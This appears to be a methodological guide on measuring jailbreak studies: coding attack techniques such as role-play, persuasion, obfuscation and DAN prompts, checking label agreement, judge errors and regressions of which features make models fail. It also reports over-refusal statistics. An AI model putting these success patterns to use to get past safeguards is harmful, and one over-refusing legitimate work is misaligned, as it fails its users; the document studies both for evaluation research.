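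GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. If it misjudged how far a rewrite had drifted from the original purpose, it could have repeated the mistake when grading the answer. On 100 answers, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. But one label was much more common than the other in that sample, so a judge that always chose the common label would also have agreed often. A stricter test would have reviewers extract the real-world content from each answer and grade it without knowing which version of the request had produced it.

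These doubts affect the exact rates more than the overall direction, because only a very large grading error would bring 87.54% down close to 3.86%.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) comes closest to an independent check of the claim about words. Kwon divided existing AdvBench requests by whether they contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms. Harmless prompts formed two more groups. The table shows how often a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, refused the 120 prompts in each group.

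| | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | 100% | 100% |
| **Harmless requests** | 59% | 8% |

The model refused every harmful request, so this test could not reveal a small effect of wording. Kwon repeated it on SmolLM2, which has weaker refusals. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, a difference of only 7 points.

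These results don't necessarily contradict Golchin and Wetter, because the two studies removed different things. An AdvBench request can avoid every word on Kwon's list and still openly state a harmful goal. Golchin and Wetter removed whole phrases that stated the goal, so a reader had to infer it. Together, the studies suggest that models respond more to an openly stated harmful purpose than to particular words. This conclusion is tentative because Kwon tested the effect of wording on only two very small models, neither of which appeared in the other study.

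A prompt set with only openly harmful requests can't show whether a model recognises harm that the user implies.

### Over-refusal as the opposite error

A model that relies too much on how a request sounds may answer harmful requests that sound harmless and refuse harmless ones that sound harmful. XSTest, a public test set, measures this over-refusal with prompts such as one asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

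Qwen2.5 refused 59% of Kwon's harmless prompts with alarming words, which came from XSTest, and 8% of the other harmless prompts. The others came from a different collection and may have been easier for other reasons, so the difference is an upper limit on the effect of the words. Kwon also measured how strongly the model's internal state registered harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.98 for both groups of harmful requests, but only 0.23 for the XSTest prompts. The model often refused these prompts even though its internal state largely distinguished them from harmful ones.

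Over-refusal also affects people doing legitimate safety work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts, all with a legitimate purpose, from a competition in which student teams defended computer systems against professional attackers. Three models released in 2024 refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups of prompts involved different tasks, so the words alone may not explain the gap.

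Campbell and colleagues found that a short list of such words predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted them well. The published rates imply that about 120 prompts contained the words and that these prompts accounted for only about 37 of the 291 refusals. Words this rare can't predict most refusals, even if they make refusal much more likely when they appear, so the result doesn't show that they were unimportant.

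Stating a legitimate purpose did not help either. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which the user mentioned being authorised or taking part in the competition, but only 13.7% when the researchers rewrote those prompts without the statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The refusal rate reached 50% for prompts that combined a claim of authority with attack-related words, although, judging by the published figures, there were only about ten of these.

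Training can cause over-refusal by teaching a model to associate refusal with the harmless parts of a harmful request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse this request may also learn to refuse ordinary requests to create a video.

They tested a remedy on a version of Llama 3 that refused almost no requests. They trained one copy on harmful requests and about 22,000 general harmless prompts, and another on the same harmful requests and only 248 harmless prompts, each written to resemble a harmful request without its harmful purpose. The table compares the results.

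| Test | Before training | General harmless prompts | Matched harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Harmless prompts that sound harmful refused (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched prompts prevented nearly all the absurd refusals of maths problems, but they also led the model to answer more harmful requests. The model still refused most of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by looking for standard phrases, so an unhelpful answer without such a phrase could be counted as compliance.

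Someone building a prompt set can apply the principle by pairing harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. Some harmless prompts should contain alarming words, and some harmful ones should avoid them. Otherwise a model can score well by learning which words usually appear with each label.

### When the prompt alone can't settle the purpose

Matched examples work only if somebody can tell which prompts are harmful, and the text of some requests doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, a network defender and an attacker may use exactly the same words to ask how a particular piece of malware stays on a computer after a restart.

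Suppose 1,000 people send that question and ten of them plan to misuse the answer. A model that has only the prompt must apply the same policy to everyone, so it either refuses 990 legitimate users or helps ten attackers. Training on the wording cannot separate the two groups, because their wording is identical.

The better policy depends on the stakes. Let q be the share of senders with a harmful purpose, H the expected harm from answering one of them, and B the benefit lost by refusing one legitimate user. Refusing everyone is better when:

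q × H > (1 − q) × B

If q is 1%, H must be more than 99 times B. That could be true of a question about a biological weapon and false of one about ordinary malware. A model can sometimes avoid the choice by giving general information and withholding the details that would make misuse easier.

A labeller can usually tell from the prompt what a full answer would contain, how dangerous it could be, and what purpose the user claims. The labeller can't tell whether the claim is true, what the user will do with the answer, or whether the user has asked for the other parts of a harmful plan in separate conversations. Even a mismatch between the request and its claimed purpose, such as a school essay that supposedly needs exact quantities, is only a reason for suspicion.

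Evidence from outside the prompt can help establish intent, including earlier messages, a verified account or the records of the person who wrote a test prompt. Human-written intent labels are most reliable when the labeller has such evidence. Each label should therefore include its source, and "undetermined" should be an option. If a labeller has to choose between harmful and safe without this evidence, the label is a guess about who usually asks the question, and a model trained on it will learn that guess as if it were a fact about the text.

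## Labelling a set of prompts and checking the labels

A label is useful only if another person with the same instructions would usually assign it too. To produce such labels, a team chooses the unit to label, writes a codebook, hides the models' results from the coders and runs a pilot. Two coders then label every item separately. The team settles the coders' disagreements and freezes the labels before testing any model.

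### Choosing the unit

A set of single prompts needs one record per prompt. For conversations, labelling every turn is safer, because a team can combine turn labels into a dialogue label but can't recover the turn labels from a dialogue label.

Coders who label conversations also need a rule about what they may know when they label each turn. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), human raters labelled every turn of 2,177 attack dialogues after learning the attacker's objective. Knowing the objective helps a rater recognise a harmless-looking opening question as part of an attack. But the rater may then mark a turn as malicious when nobody could have known that at the time, and a guard model trained on such labels might learn to flag innocent openings. Coders can avoid this by labelling each turn using only that turn and the ones before it, then learning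 the objective and labelling the dialogue as a whole.

If a program built the prompts by combining templates with requests, anyone checking the labels should review the templates and requests, since the combined prompts only repeat the labels given to those parts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, put 50 harmful requests into each of 100 templates and sent the results to seven models, which gave 35,000 rows. One wrong label on a template would therefore appear in 350 rows. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of the Jailbreak*, assigned harm categories to 125 requests and combined each request with 912 rewriting strategies, so the harm labels on their 114,000 prompts come from only 125 decisions.

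### Writing the codebook

For each feature, the codebook needs a definition, a schematic example, a near miss and rules for distinguishing it from similar features. The coding tests for pressure, role-play, obfuscation and concealed intent can serve as definitions, but coders will still find cases that seem to fit two labels.

Damianakis and Psounis settle many of these cases with one-line rules. Faking an earlier reply from the model is structural spoofing, while dictating its next reply is a constraint on the output. Arguing that the model shouldn't refuse is social engineering, but forbidding a refusal without arguing for it is a constraint on the output. If two techniques in the same class fit, the coder assigns the more specific one, or both if they are equally specific.

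The coder applies the tests in a fixed order. After decoding any hidden text, the coder looks for faked formatting, then constraints on the answer, then scenarios, then reasons to comply. Plain instruction comes last because every prompt contains an instruction, so a coder who started there might stop too soon.

### A sample record

Suppose a prompt has the form [the model plays a retired banker] + [the user must have the text tonight] + [request], where the request is for a letter that deceives bank customers. A tester wrote it from a plain version of the request. Its record could look like this:

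| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Fraud | [request] |
| Persuasion pressure | Present | [the user must have the text tonight] |
| Role-play framing | Dominant | [the model plays a retired banker] |
| Obfuscation | Absent | – |
| Intent concealment | Absent | The request states the deception openly |
| Intent sentence | The user wants a usable letter for deceiving bank customers | The tester's plain request |
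| Coder confidence | High for role-play, medium for pressure | The deadline could be part of the scene |

"Dominant" should describe the text, not its effect on a model. A workable rule is to call a feature dominant if most of the wrapper would stop making sense without it, and to allow at most one dominant feature per prompt. When a report needs one label per prompt, the team can use the dominant feature.

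The last column makes disagreements easier to settle, because the coders can see whether they relied on different words or interpreted the same words differently. Confidence ratings show which prompts need a third opinion. They also let an analyst repeat the main analysis without the doubtful labels.

### Hiding results and running a pilot

Coders should not see whether a prompt worked, how the model answered it, what the other coder chose or what label a program proposed. A source's name can also reveal a technique, so the human coder in Damianakis and Psounis's check worked without seeing the sources either. In a dialogue, the coder needs the model's earlier replies to understand the later turns, but the team can still remove the final reply.

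The pilot shows where the codebook is unclear. In Liu and colleagues' study, three authors independently sorted 78 jailbreak templates, discussed their differences, revised the categories and sorted the templates again until they agreed. This is a good way to develop categories, but it can't show how well the finished categories work, because the authors had already discussed every template.

In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, twelve trainee coders labelled 34 utterances and matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time. After seeing the reference and revising their work, they matched it 92.3% of the time. According to the paper, the second figure measures how the trainees responded to the reference, not how reliably they code. A team should therefore finish its pilot with a batch of new prompts that nobody has discussed, and keep the pilot prompts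 out of the final agreement figures.

### Measuring agreement

Two coders can agree often just because a feature is uncommon and both usually mark it as absent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders look for persuasion pressure in 100 prompts.

| | B: pressure | B: no pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: pressure** | 10 | 8 | 18 |
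| **A: no pressure** | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| **Total** | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 prompts, so observed agreement is 0.85. If each coder had assigned the same number of labels at random, they would both have said "pressure" with probability 0.18 × 0.17 and both "no pressure" with probability 0.82 × 0.83. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.711, and so:

κ = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

At least one coder saw pressure in 25 prompts, but both saw it in only ten. The 85% agreement rate doesn't show this because most of the agreement comes from the 75 prompts in which neither coder saw pressure. Kappa is also imprecise with only 100 prompts, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.72.

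Poor agreement matters because wrong labels usually make differences between groups look smaller than they are. For example, if prompts with pressure succeed 30% of the time and others 10%, the real gap is 20 points. If 40% of the prompts labelled as pressure don't contain any, the labelled group succeeds only 22% of the time, and the measured gap is at most 12 points.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. If half of the prompts had contained pressure, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for some subsets in which one annotator always chose the most common label, although the annotators mostly agreed. It therefore gives raw agreement, kappa and a third measure, Gwet's AC₁, all calculated before the annotators resolved their differences. AC₁ estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share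 of items marked positive. In the example above, q is 0.175 and AC₁ is 0.79. Because kappa and AC₁ can differ this much, it is worth publishing the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate either measure.

When prompts can have several labels, the team should calculate kappa for each feature, because an overall figure can hide low agreement on some of them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), two experts looked for persuasion techniques in 53 answers written by AI models. Kappa was 0.847 when the researchers pooled all the decisions, which gives common techniques the most weight, and 0.597 when they averaged over techniques. Both figures may overstate how well the experts agreed before any discussion, because the paper reports them as the result of a discussion that resolved disagreements.

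Under a stricter test, two coders agree on a prompt only if they chose the same set of labels. The *DeliChess* trainees at first matched 65.4% of the reference labels but got all three labels right for only 35.3% of the utterances. Jaccard similarity gives partial credit by dividing the number of labels both coders chose by the number chosen by at least one of them. In *TRACE* (2026), which covers multi-turn attacks, two people listing the cues in a conversation had a Jaccard similarity of 0.71.

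Kappa can't compare intent sentences written in free text. A third person can instead judge whether each pair of sentences names the same aim, and the team can report the share of pairs that match.

### Settling disagreements and freezing the labels

The team should calculate agreement before anyone discusses the results, because discussion raises it. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites agreement figures for a widely used propaganda dataset. Initial agreement on which phrases used which technique was between 0.24 and 0.28 on gamma, a measure suited to marked passages. It rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after a third annotator helped to consolidate the labels. The later figures describe the finished dataset, so the initial ones are a better guide to what two new coders would probably achieve.

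The two coders can settle most disagreements by comparing the words they relied on, and a third coder can decide the rest. If a decision creates a new rule, somebody has to recheck the earlier prompts it applies to. The file should keep both original labels next to the final one, since prompts that two careful coders labelled differently may be ambiguous.

Freezing the labels means saving a dated version with its codebook before sending the prompts to any model being evaluated. If someone later finds a mistake, the team can correct it in a new version and report the results under both versions. If the labels aren't frozen, the team can easily end up rechecking only the prompts with surprising results, which biases the labels towards what the team expected.

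### How well models recognise techniques

Labelling thousands of prompts twice by hand is expensive, so many teams use a language model instead. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 91 of their hand-labelled dialogues, mostly in Italian, in which a student had jailbroken the target model. They asked GPT-5 to name the techniques, with or without the taxonomy in its instructions. The table shows its average recall, the share of the human labels that it found.

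| Level of the taxonomy | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Top (seven families) | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Lowest | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 missed about three quarters of the families. It did much better when it only had to detect a jailbreak attempt, recognising 65.9% of the dialogues without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it.

The recall figures are hard to interpret for several reasons. The human labels covered the techniques in each dialogue, but GPT-5's task was to find those likely to make the assistant comply next, so it may have left out techniques it detected but rated ineffective. When GPT-5 worked without the taxonomy, the researchers had to match its own terms to the nearest category. They didn't report precision (the share of GPT-5's labels that were right), and a model that named all seven families every time would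 have had perfect recall at the top level. They also didn't report how well the human coders agreed, so some of the misses may come from doubtful human labels. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Damianakis and Psounis used a model that scored 0.92 on techniques against a human coder, but its task was easier. It labelled single texts from a full list of techniques and had to quote the words behind each label. More than 99.5% of the quotes appeared word for word in the text, so the model rarely invented quotes, but this doesn't show that the quotes supported the labels. Giving the model eight records at once also changed the labels slightly. Two runs on the same 64 records agreed at 0.97 on techniques, while the labels from batches of eight agreed with the one-at-a-time labels at 0.94.

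### Two machine-labelling set-ups

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to track which techniques an automated attacker favoured during training. Pan and colleagues labelled their prompts to study which features lead to harmful answers.

| | Wen and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 20 subcategories, including "none of these" | 37 features |
| Labeller | Qwen2.5-72B | Rules for countable features, GPT-4o for features of meaning and style |
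| Several labels per prompt | Only if at least two have high confidence | Yes, each feature has its own value |
| Evidence for each label | A quote and a confidence rating | None in the published tone prompt, which forbids analysis |
| Reported validation | No comparison with human labels | "Manual sampling and verification", without a figure |

Wen and colleagues gave the classifier both the original request and the rewritten prompt, and told it to classify the changes rather than the topic. That should make concealed intent easier to spot. But their categories overlap. An academic pretext fits three: "academic/educational pretext", "legitimacy pretext", which includes claims that something is only for research, and "role-playing", whose listed characteristics include academic framing. They also use "role-playing" to mean that the attacker claims an identity, which is different from giving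 the model one. No category clearly covers emotional pleas, urgency or threats, so we can't tell from the results whether the attacker learned to use them. Wen and colleagues also ran the classifier on SORRY-Bench prompts whose rewriting technique was already known, and comparing its labels with those techniques would have been an easy partial check.

Pan and colleagues' rules give the same answer every time, so they suit features such as length. But a repeatable rule can still measure the wrong thing. They calculate lexical richness as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which partly measures length because longer texts repeat more words. Tone, which GPT-4o labels, is a meaningful feature, but the published prompt doesn't define a commanding or a requesting tone.

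### Validating machine labels

The best check is to have two people label a sample without seeing the model's labels, then compare how well the model agrees with each person to how well the two people agree with each other. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) did this for persuasion strategies. On 100 items, the kappa between the two people was 0.660, and GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.570 with one of them and 0.735 with the other. GPT-5.1 therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

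Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistakes. In the same study, GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 agreed with each other at 0.817, more than GPT-5.1 agreed with either person. Hossain and colleagues used a majority vote among six models for their harm categories, but such a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the models make.

Asking a reviewer whether the machine's label is right is also a weaker test, since the reviewer may accept a reasonable label without thinking of a better one. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), an expert checked 100 labels from a 41-strategy scheme this way and confirmed 84, and most of the errors involved neighbouring strategies. The paper reports accuracy rather than kappa because the expert had not labelled the items independently.

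A validation report should also count false positives and false negatives separately, as *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends, because one agreement score can hide whether a labeller marks too much or too little. *INFUSE* (2026) tests whether planted instructions can take over AI agents. Its single GPT-4o-mini judge had a kappa of 0.527 with the human consensus and found only 60% of the cases in which the agent had complied with the planted instructions, so relying on it would have made the agents look safer than they were.

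### Common mistakes and how they show

| Mistake | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coders infer labels from success | Successful prompts have more labels than failed ones, and the gap shrinks when new coders work without the results | Hide the results and recode a sample |
| Coders or programs match keywords | "Urgent" triggers a pressure label even in a passage the user only wants translated, while a reworded plea gets none | Add near misses and paraphrases to the check |
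| A feature is rare | Overall agreement is high, but the feature's own kappa is low, undefined or based on a few prompts | Search for likely examples and report the feature separately |
| A technique spans several turns | Each turn seems harmless, or coders agree about the dialogue but mark different turns | Add a dialogue label with the first and last turn |

Any overall agreement score can be uninformative for a rare feature. If 1% of prompts use a technique, a random sample of 300 will contain about three examples. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), neither coder found any cases of one strategy, so kappa was undefined, while another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was a perfect 1.00. That score doesn't measure whether the coders would recognise the strategy if they saw it.

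Accuracy has the same weakness. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a separate classifier for each type of jailbreak, reached more than 80% accuracy on every type, and used the resulting labels in later experiments. For a type found in 6% of prompts, a classifier that labelled every prompt "no" would be 94% accurate. Scores for individual techniques reveal the problem. When *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) tested automatic labelling, "guilt by association" had only 22 to 32 examples per language and an F1 score of zero in all three languages listed.

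A team can search for rare features, for example by checking every prompt that a keyword search or a model flags, plus a random sample of the rest. It then has to record each prompt's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, or these features will seem more common than they are.

Techniques that develop over several turns need their own label. Damianakis and Psounis label each turn of an escalating conversation separately, and their taxonomy doesn't cover the sequence. Someone reading only those labels could see that a user had appealed to an earlier answer, but not that each request went slightly further than the last. A dialogue label for escalation records that increase, along with the turns where it starts and ends.

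## Measuring which features predict a model's failures

A model fails here when it gives an answer that the judge marks as harmful. A technique's success rate depends partly on the requests it is used in, the models it is tested on and the other features that appear with it. To measure the technique's own effect, a tester has to vary these separately and then fit a statistical model to the results.

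### Plain and wrapped versions of every request

The tester sends each request to each model in plain form, as a baseline, and inside several wrappers. Each answer becomes one row of data, with the technique labels as columns.

| Request | Template | Model | Persuasion pressure | Role-play framing | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
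| 1 | 12 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A logistic regression estimates the probability of failure, p, from these columns. It adds up effects on the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because adding percentage points could produce predictions below 0% or above 100%. A suitable model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + uᵣ + vₜ + γₘ + Σ βₖxₖ + Σ δⱼₖxⱼxₖ + Σ θₖₘxₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The log-odds of failure for a typical plain request to a reference model |
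| uᵣ | How easily request r draws a harmful answer, whatever the wrapper |
| vₜ | How much better or worse template t works than its features predict |
| γₘ | How much more or less often model m fails than the reference model |
| βₖ | The effect of feature k, where xₖ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not |
| δⱼₖ | The interaction between features j and k |
| θₖₘ | How feature k's effect on model m differs from its effect on the reference model |

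Statisticians usually treat uᵣ and vₜ as random draws from a larger population of requests and templates, which makes this a *mixed* model. The results can then apply to requests and templates outside the test set, with wider margins of error.

Requests vary so much in how often they succeed that leaving out uᵣ can make a comparison misleading. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a mixed model of this kind, with terms for the target model, attack strategy and scenario, and random terms for the prompt and the person who ran the attack. The standard deviation between prompts was 1.92 on the log-odds scale. If a typical prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier succeeds 43% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation harder succeeds 1.6% of the time. Two equally good techniques could therefore have very different success rates if testers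 tried them on different prompts.

A feature's coefficient, β, is easier to read as an odds ratio, e^β. A feature with an odds ratio of 3 raises a 2% failure rate to about 6% and a 30% rate to about 56%. The change in percentage points depends on the starting rate even without an interaction, so a report should give predicted failure rates as well as coefficients.

Whether the regression needs interaction terms depends on the features. In the eight-way role-play experiment, a logistic regression without them would have predicted about 35% harmful compliance for a scenario with instructions, but the actual rate was 65.8%. By contrast, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers attacks that append a string of characters to a request, reports interactions that were small compared with the main effects.

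Interactions also take more data to measure than average effects. Suppose a tester sends 250 prompts for each of the four combinations of two features, and failure rates are around 20%. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the average effect of one feature and about 10 for the interaction. Halving the interaction's margin would take four times as many prompts.

### Judge errors that differ between attacks

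No regression can correct a judge that makes different mistakes on different attacks. If the true failure rate is t, the judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the measured rate is:

measured rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

The following example uses made-up numbers for two techniques that work equally well.

| | Role-play | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
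| True failure rate | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful answers caught | 95% | 60% |
| Other answers wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Measured failure rate | 23% | 16% |

The judge creates a 7-point gap by missing harmful answers in code. Testing more prompts would make this figure more precise but would not correct it. If s and f were the same for both techniques, the judge's errors would shrink any true gap but would not reverse it, provided the judge did better than chance.

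Maple and colleagues gave this as a reason for not publishing comparative results with version 0.7 of the MLCommons methodology. They warned that a judge's overall accuracy can hide systematic weaknesses on particular attacks, and asked for reliability checks on each attack family in the later benchmark. A tester with human labels for a sample from each family can estimate s and f separately and solve the equation for t.

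The problem can change which attack appears strongest. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two other Claude models with automated attacks. A first scorer flagged possible successes, and a panel of five models from different companies reviewed them. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. The first column of rates below is calculated from the published share of flagged answers that the panel confirmed.

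| Attack on Opus 4.8 | Flagged by the first scorer | Confirmed by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting, one try | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Tree search over many rewrites | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| Repeated refinement of one prompt | 49.4% | 7.7% |

The first scorer rated repeated refinement about three times as successful as tree search, but the panel rated it slightly less successful. The panel isn't a perfect standard either, because its strictest member judged 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful and its most lenient judged 66.5% harmful. The panel also didn't review harmful answers that the first scorer had missed.

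### Success rates in 1,364 Italian dialogues

Most published rates come from data without matched requests, such as the data from an exercise in which Giarrusso and colleagues had students attack the model Minerva-7B. The table adds a rough 95% interval to each published rate, calculated as if every dialogue were independent.

| Technique family | Successes / dialogues | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
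| Ready-made automatic attacks | 12 / 51 | 23.5% | 14.0–36.8% |
| Data poisoning, including gradual escalation | 34 / 198 | 17.2% | 12.6–23.0% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 105 / 696 | 15.1% | 12.6–17.9% |
| Persuasion | 36 / 250 | 14.4% | 10.6–19.3% |
| Cognitive overload | 38 / 289 | 13.1% | 9.7–17.5% |
| Goal conflict | 74 / 624 | 11.9% | 9.6–14.6% |
| Privilege escalation | 11 / 100 | 11.0% | 6.3–18.6% |
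| Obfuscation | 13 / 139 | 9.4% | 5.5–15.3% |
| No technique | 7 / 110 | 6.4% | 3.1–12.6% |

Persuasion seems clearly better than obfuscation, with 14.4% against 9.4%. But the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.144 × 0.856 / 250 + 0.094 × 0.906 / 139) ≈ 0.033

The gap is therefore 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to +11.6, so obfuscation could be slightly better. A study would need about 640 dialogues of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. The evidence that techniques help at all is somewhat stronger, since impersonation beat plain requests by 8.7 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 14.0.

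Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 48 students produced about 28 dialogues each, and a skilled student may have succeeded with whatever technique they tried. The persuasion and obfuscation groups also overlap, since some dialogues have both labels.

Differences in the mix of tasks can also distort comparisons between techniques. Students worked on nine tasks, which included eliciting biased statements, obtaining harmful information and making the model reveal a hidden word. The task of getting round an arbitrary restriction had a success rate of 48%, compared with an average of 13.6%. Suppose persuasion and obfuscation each succeeded 48% of the time on that task and 8% of the time on the others. If that task made up 15% of the persuasion dialogues but only 5% of the obfuscation dialogues, the overall success rates would be 14% for persuasion and 10% for obfuscation, even though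 neither technique was better at any task.

Giarrusso and colleagues also give success rates for each technique within each task. These allow fairer comparisons, but most groups contain few dialogues because the 1,364 dialogues are spread over nine tasks and dozens of techniques. The sample is also small for "DAN" prompts, a well-known kind of jailbreak that tells the model to play an unrestricted AI. They succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues (31.8%), with a confidence interval of 16% to 53%.

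Presenting the request as harmless research or a game was the only technique that succeeded at least once on every task. It was also among the most common techniques, so it had more chances to succeed. Trying every technique equally often on every task makes it easier to judge how widely each one works.

### A causal study of 37 features

Pan and colleagues tried to identify which features cause failures, not just which accompany them. They sorted the seven models' answers into five overlapping classes: harmful content, warnings, refusals, positive guidance and neutral information. They then used *causal discovery*, a family of methods that estimate which variables cause which from patterns in data. The result is a graph in which an arrow from a feature to a class of answers marks the feature as a direct cause.

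The leading direct causes of harmful answers included a persona with idealised positive traits, the number of steps in the task, the amount of background information and the type of encryption. The importance of task steps fits the role-play experiment, where instructions had a larger effect than a persona. The persona result suggests that testers shouldn't look only for personas that are villains or unrestricted AIs.

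Most of the 37 features describe the template a request uses, so their values are the same in all 350 rows that share one of the study's 100 templates. Suppose 20 templates have a feature and 80 don't, and failure rates vary between templates with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The margin of error for the feature's effect is then about 12 points. Treating the 35,000 rows as independent, with an average failure rate of 30%, would give a margin of only 1.2 points.

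With 37 features and 100 templates, many features probably appear together. If templates with positive personas also tend to set long tasks, few examples will separate the two effects. Adding and removing the persona in the same template would test its effect more directly.

The training and validation data also shared the same templates and requests. Pan and colleagues set aside 5,000 rows for validation, with a similar mix of answer classes in both sets, but they did not keep any templates out of training. Their classifier's F1 score of 0.81 therefore doesn't show how well it would handle new templates.

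To check that the graph reflected real patterns, the researchers randomly shuffled which answers went with which features and trained again. The graph shrank from 213 arrows to 78. The two graphs differed by 135 arrows, which is exactly the size of the drop, so all 78 arrows in the second graph must also have been in the first. These may describe relations among the features, which the shuffling did not break. The test shows that the other 135 arrows depend on how features and answers were paired, but not that they represent causes, because shuffling would also destroy an ordinary correlation.

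A comparison with two standard causal-discovery methods gives slightly more support. One method found 174 arrows, all of which are in Pan and colleagues' graph. The other found 381, including every arrow in that graph, so all three methods agree on 174 arrows. But they used the same 100 templates, so their agreement can't separate the effects of features that always appear together.

The lists of direct causes also do little to distinguish harmful answers from other outcomes. The same five features lead the lists for harmful answers and for warnings, and four of the five also appear for refusals. Some overlap makes sense because an answer can contain both harmful content and a warning, and a feature that prevents refusals affects both classes. The lists don't show whether each feature makes an outcome more or less likely. They also include only the five most frequent causes, and the complete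 lists may differ more.

The seven models date from August 2023 to October 2024. Positive personas, task steps and background information are reasonable to include in a new test, but this study doesn't establish how much they affect newer models.

### Predicting failure from a model's internal state

Some researchers look for predictors inside the model instead of in the prompt. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open models. They report 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 × 300, possibly because they also counted the requests with no attack applied. They recorded the model's internal numbers for each prompt just before the model began its answer, then used them to train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict whether the attack would work.

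When the test prompts used the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training, one at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model that they describe as having no safety fine-tuning.

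One possible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise attack methods. If one method usually works and another usually fails, a probe can predict the result by identifying the method. It can't do this when the test uses a method it has never seen. A score below 50% suggests that features associated with success in the known attacks were associated with failure in the new one.

The same distinction applies to any model that predicts failures, including the regression above. The meaning of a good prediction depends on which data the tester held out of training.

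| Kept out of training | What a good prediction supports |
|---|---|
| Random rows | The features predict failure for these requests, templates and models |
| Some requests | The result extends to new requests |
| Some templates | The result extends to new wordings of known techniques |
| A whole technique | The result extends to unfamiliar techniques |
| A whole target model | The result extends to other models |

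Other work seems to conflict with this. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) reviews research that explains jailbreaks in general by a change in a few internal directions. In one such study, Ball and colleagues found that many kinds of jailbreak weakened an internal signal of harmfulness, and that a direction calculated from one kind also helped to block others.

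These results don't contradict those of Kirch and colleagues, because Ball and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers, while the held-out test only read them. A strong enough push towards refusal may stop many attacks, even if other signals determine which attacks succeed without it. The role-play experiments showed that such a push can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so blocking several attacks doesn't prove that they work in the same way.

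Researchers still disagree about how much one signal explains. Kumar and Ahuja cite a finding that in 90% of successful jailbreaks the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse. They argue that the cause can differ between jailbreaks and between requests, and they look for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse a given jailbreak. In a Llama model, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. But finding a small set of changes for each prompt doesn't by itself show that the causes differ, since many prompts could need some of the same changes.

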